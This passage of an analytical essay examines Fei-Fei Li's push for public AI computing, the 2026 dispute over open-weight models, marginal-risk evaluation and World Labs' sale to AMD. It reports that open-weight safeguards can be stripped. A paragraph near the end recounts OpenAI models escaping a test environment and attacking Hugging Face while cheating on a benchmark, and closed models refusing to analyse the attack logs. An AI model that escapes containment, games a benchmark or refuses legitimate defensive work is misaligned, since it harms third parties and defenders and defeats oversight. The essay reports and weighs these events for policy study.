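In June 2026, Li told *Scientific American* that federal investment in science had not grown "for many, many years", while computing, data and talent were moving rapidly into private companies. She welcomed the technology those companies produce, but said the trend was "not sustainable in the long term" because basic research trains people and supplies the ideas that industry later develops.

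Li was blunter in November, when she appeared with AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, at CoRL, a robotics conference in Austin. According to 雷峰网's Chinese transcript, *李飞飞对话苏姿丰*, she called the failure to fund the public sector properly one of the greatest mistakes of a historic moment. She said that universities and nonprofits were severely short of computing power, and that society needed them to study how AI systems behave, build tests for those systems, and tell the public and governments what was good and bad about them.

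Su agreed that part of AMD's job was to set aside some of its computing for universities and long-term research. She gave no amount or date and noted that demand far exceeded supply. Because AMD sells the chips that a public programme would buy, Li's new job gave her a commercial interest in a policy she had supported since 2020.

### Would public computing replace released weights?

If companies stopped releasing weights, universities would keep the models they had already downloaded. A project like s1 could go on much as before, but the base model it built on would slowly fall behind the best closed models. To keep up, universities would have to train their own base models.

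Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens. By the usual rough rule of six operations per weight for each token, training the 32-billion-weight version behind s1 took about 3.5×10²⁴ operations, some 140,000 times as many as the fine-tuning. At 2024 prices, the training run would have cost about $3.5 million. Including failed experiments, data and salaries could multiply that figure several times.

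A single laboratory could not easily pay this, but the run would use less than 1% of the yearly budget that the task force proposed for the National AI Research Resource. Every university could then use the result, which is the best argument for the shared centres in the HAI essay. Swiss public institutions did something similar in September 2025, when ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights, together with its code and an account of its training data. It did not match the best company models of the time.

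American funding is much further from that goal. The $35 million NAIRR operations centre will mostly coordinate computing that others supply. Hoke reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) has awarded another $24.5 million for a National Data Platform, which will help scientists find and share data. The $100 million for regional hubs comes closest to buying new capacity, but NSF intends it for students and teachers as well as researchers. If all of it were spent on training at 2024 prices, it would pay for one model at SB 53's threshold, with no money left for the computing needed to study that model.

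So a public programme could replace the mid-sized open models that most academic projects need, but only with more funding than the present one has. Even with the larger budget, universities could not do all the testing that Li described at CoRL. To learn how a company's newest model behaves, researchers need access to that model. If it is closed, they would have to use the company's own service under its terms, however many chips they had. The safe harbor in the California report therefore becomes more important if open weights become scarce.

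## Stronger open models and the dispute over misuse, 2026

In mid-July 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The release rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to talk of cracking down on Chinese AI, as Shepard reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026).

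According to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the federal government had already begun to require advance notice of new models, and the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two closed models offline under an export-control order. Officials were now weighing similar scrutiny of Chinese open models, and some were reportedly considering banning American companies from using them. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, championed open weights, while others in the administration accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

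A ban on companies could also have affected universities. Li's co-authors built s1 on a Chinese model, and many researchers download such models from Hugging Face, an American company.

### The gap between open and closed models

In October 2025, before Kimi K3 was released, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmark scores. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Chinese developers could get within "a few months" of the American frontier by training on the outputs of American models. Stanford HAI's AI Index put the gap at a few percentage points in 2025, but it compared American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones. A lag of a few months is therefore a reasonable but imprecise estimate, and it leaves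 out any stronger models that companies have built but not released.

The strongest open models are free to download but expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost 90 times as many as the Qwen model behind s1. Even at one byte per weight, it would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, while the s1 group used 16 for its fine-tuning. This supports Li's campaign for public computing, since many university laboratories could not run such a model on their own machines. The expense is less of an obstacle to a determined attacker, who could rent 35 chips for $70 to $140 an hour at the rates assumed earlier for s1.

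### The misuse argument

People who worry about powerful open models start from the fact that nobody can undo a release. Anthropic could withdraw its two models because it controlled the machines that held the weights, but Moonshot cannot withdraw Kimi K3.

Open models also have weaker safeguards. Someone who runs the weights privately can remove the model's trained refusals and leave out the separate filters that the owner of a closed model usually adds to check requests and answers. The developer also cannot see private use, so it cannot identify and ban someone who repeatedly asks for help with an attack.

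If open models trail closed ones by a few months, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will probably reach an open one soon afterwards. A closed company's safeguards then delay misuse by roughly those few months, and society has that long to prepare.

Amodei made the points about irreversible release, safeguards and monitoring in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under Bengio, Li's opponent over SB 1047, made the same points. Amodei has a commercial interest in the argument because closed-model companies stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models, as Axios noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics such as Sacks warned of regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. That objection applies less to Bengio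 because he is an academic.

Safeguards on open models may not always be easy to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with about 7 billion weights. Because these models had never learned the material, they were much harder to adapt for dangerous uses than models that had only learned to refuse. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a request, and the result may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

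### The letter of 24 July and Anthropic's reply

A week after Kimi K3 appeared, technology companies opposed restrictions on open weights in a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including AMD, Nvidia, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. World Labs is not on the published list, but this is little evidence of Li's opinion, since a company may not sign a letter for many reasons. AMD signed before it announced that it was buying World Labs, so its signature is not evidence of her opinion either.

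Much of the letter resembles arguments Li had made since 2024. The signatories wrote that startups, universities and public institutions could build on open models without training their own. They asked the government to expand computing for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions".

They also conceded a point that Li had left out of her essay against SB 1047. "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer’s control," they wrote, adding that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They accepted much of the misuse argument but not the conclusion that governments should prohibit open weights. They argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that many independent researchers can find flaws that a single company would miss.

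Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In his reply, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

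Amodei disagreed most with the claim about defence. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, above all in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a vaccination campaign takes years. He considered the question open and wanted tests to settle it.

Amodei praised industry proposals that would exempt less capable models from testing, including those from startups and universities. The exemption would protect university researchers who make small models but, as with SB 1047, would not guarantee them access to strong ones. How much they would lose depends on how often tests would stop a release and whether Chinese companies would submit to testing. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons.

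The two sides also differed over distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. The signatories defended it as a normal research technique, while Amodei wanted action against "industrial-scale" operations that help Chinese developers catch up. The s1 project was a small example, training Qwen on 1,000 pieces of reasoning written by Gemini. Amodei does not seem to be targeting work on that scale, but a loosely written law could cover it.

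### Marginal risk

Loss of control over a model matters only if people can do more harm with it than they could without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, centers on this comparison. Its 25 authors included researchers from Princeton and Li's university, and Bommasani was later first author of the California report.

They asked anyone who claims that open models create a particular danger to work through six steps:

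1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Show what open models add, compared with closed models and ordinary tools such as web search.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

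The authors applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, on subjects ranging from phishing to biological weapons. Most of the studies had skipped some steps, and the authors judged the evidence too thin to show how much risk open models added. In most cases nobody had measured the added risk, so the finding did not show that it was small.

Better measurements now exist for biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. They attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks.

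This is good evidence that a mid-2025 model could not turn a novice into a capable virologist, but weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and the group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. If open models lagged by a few months, they had reached a similar level by about the end of 2025. The trial therefore provides little evidence about Kimi K3, and none about what an experienced biologist could do with it.

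Evidence on cyberattacks now gives more support than before to people who fear misuse. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically, partly because defenders could use the same tools. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported results for two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both took over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

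The institute ran these tests with the models' safeguards off, as an attacker could with an equally strong open-weight model. If open models keep trailing by a few months, one could reach this level in 2027. But a real company might be harder to break into, because the tests had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

An incident in July 2026 supports both sides. OpenAI's closed models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Keeping the weights closed did not prevent a serious attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, Axios reported, so the company used open models that it could run itself. Companies with closed models could reduce this advantage of open models by giving vetted defenders less restricted versions,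 but a company under attack may not have time to apply, or may not want to send its logs to an outsider.

Marginal risk is a useful test for a single release, but it can miss a danger that builds up over many. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight models, OpenAI fine-tuned one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It found that the fine-tuned model was weaker than its closed model o3 and added at most a little to the biological abilities of existing open models. This was the kind of careful check that SB 1047 would have encouraged. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so ten models could each pass by adding a little and together add a great deal. A regulator would need to compare new models with a fixed level of danger as well as with existing models.

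### Landay's argument for fully open models

James Landay, a director of Stanford HAI who wrote its October 2025 essay about industry's retreat from open science with Li and two others, thought the July letter did not go far enough. Speaking for himself and not for Li, he told Stanford HAI in August 2026 that he welcomed open weights as progress, but that publishing weights without the training data and code amounts to "open distribution", not an open model.

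Landay's standard is the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which has nearly the same requirements as the strict definition of open-source AI. Without the training data, he said, researchers cannot study how it shapes a model's cultural assumptions or check how fairly it represents different groups. He also argued that most major advances in AI came from published research that other laboratories could examine and build on. He wanted universities to build leading models because they can work on longer timelines than companies and pursue questions that bring in no revenue.

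The s1 project illustrates Landay's point, because Li's co-authors could only infer from Qwen's behaviour what it had learned in its original training. But he overstates it when he suggests that researchers without the training data can only observe a finished system from outside, since those who have the weights can also examine its internal calculations.

He considers dependence on a few companies dangerous in itself, and cites the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic as an example of how suddenly people can lose access to a closed model. He does not say what a university should do if its own open model could help someone build a weapon. Publishing the training data would let outsiders check whether the developer had removed dangerous material from it, as O'Brien and colleagues did with theirs. Publishing the full recipe as well would make it easier for others to train a version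 that includes that material.

### World Labs and the sale to AMD

Li's own company, World Labs, has not released the weights of its main models. It publishes the code of Spark, which displays three-dimensional scenes in a web browser but is not an AI model. Customers use Marble, the model that generates such scenes, through the company's website or API. In June 2026 its Hugging Face page listed no public models or datasets. World Labs also does not appear to have released the weights of Atlas, its newest model.

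Li described Atlas at CoRL in November, in a talk transcribed in 凤凰网's *547亿元收购后首次同台！李飞飞对话苏姿丰，详解统一世界模型Atlas* (2026). Atlas can generate a scene from a text description or reconstruct a real place from photographs. Given two photographs of Stanford's main quadrangle, it produced a plausible but inaccurate version. With eight, it reproduced nearly everything correctly except the church, which none of the photographs showed. With 33, all taken at ground level, it included the church and could show the quadrangle from the air.

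The fears about viruses and network attacks hardly apply to a model like this. Someone might use it to map a building before a break-in or to fake footage of a real place, but those harms are far smaller. If AMD keeps Atlas closed, it will more likely be for commercial reasons than for safety. That would fit Li's view that each company should choose for itself.

When it announced the sale on 28 September 2026, World Labs (2026) said it and AMD were committed to an open AI "ecosystem" of hardware, software and "widely accessible open models". World Labs gave no dates or licence terms in the announcement, and did not say whether Marble or Atlas would be among the open models. Li published an essay about the move the same day, "To Seek a Newer World", and a post on X. In the post, quoted by Oreskovic, she attributed the sale to the need to develop models and hardware together, and wrote that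 AI is "hobbled in efficiency" without a focused hardware effort.

With the purchase complete, the World Labs researchers will continue their work on models at AMD while advising its engineers, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). AMD's venture arm had already invested in two World Labs funding rounds, as described in AMD's *Investing in World Labs*.

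AMD has good commercial reasons to favour open models. People who run a downloaded model can choose whose chips to buy, whereas customers of a closed service leave that choice to its owner. AMD also has to persuade developers that its chips and software are a practical alternative to Nvidia's. It trained a 16-billion-weight language model from scratch on its own chips, and AMD's *Introducing Instella-MoE* presents the model as "fully open". Outside developers can treat such a model as a working demonstration of AMD's hardware.

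Li is now a senior executive at AMD, which profits when more people run open models, and she presumably owns part of the company because it paid in shares. This gives her a more direct interest in rules for open weights than the investment critics cited in 2024 did.

Li does not appear to have said publicly how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep the weights closed. She wants public researchers to test AI systems, but she has yet to explain what a government should do if they find that an open model already on thousands of computers can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did for $168.
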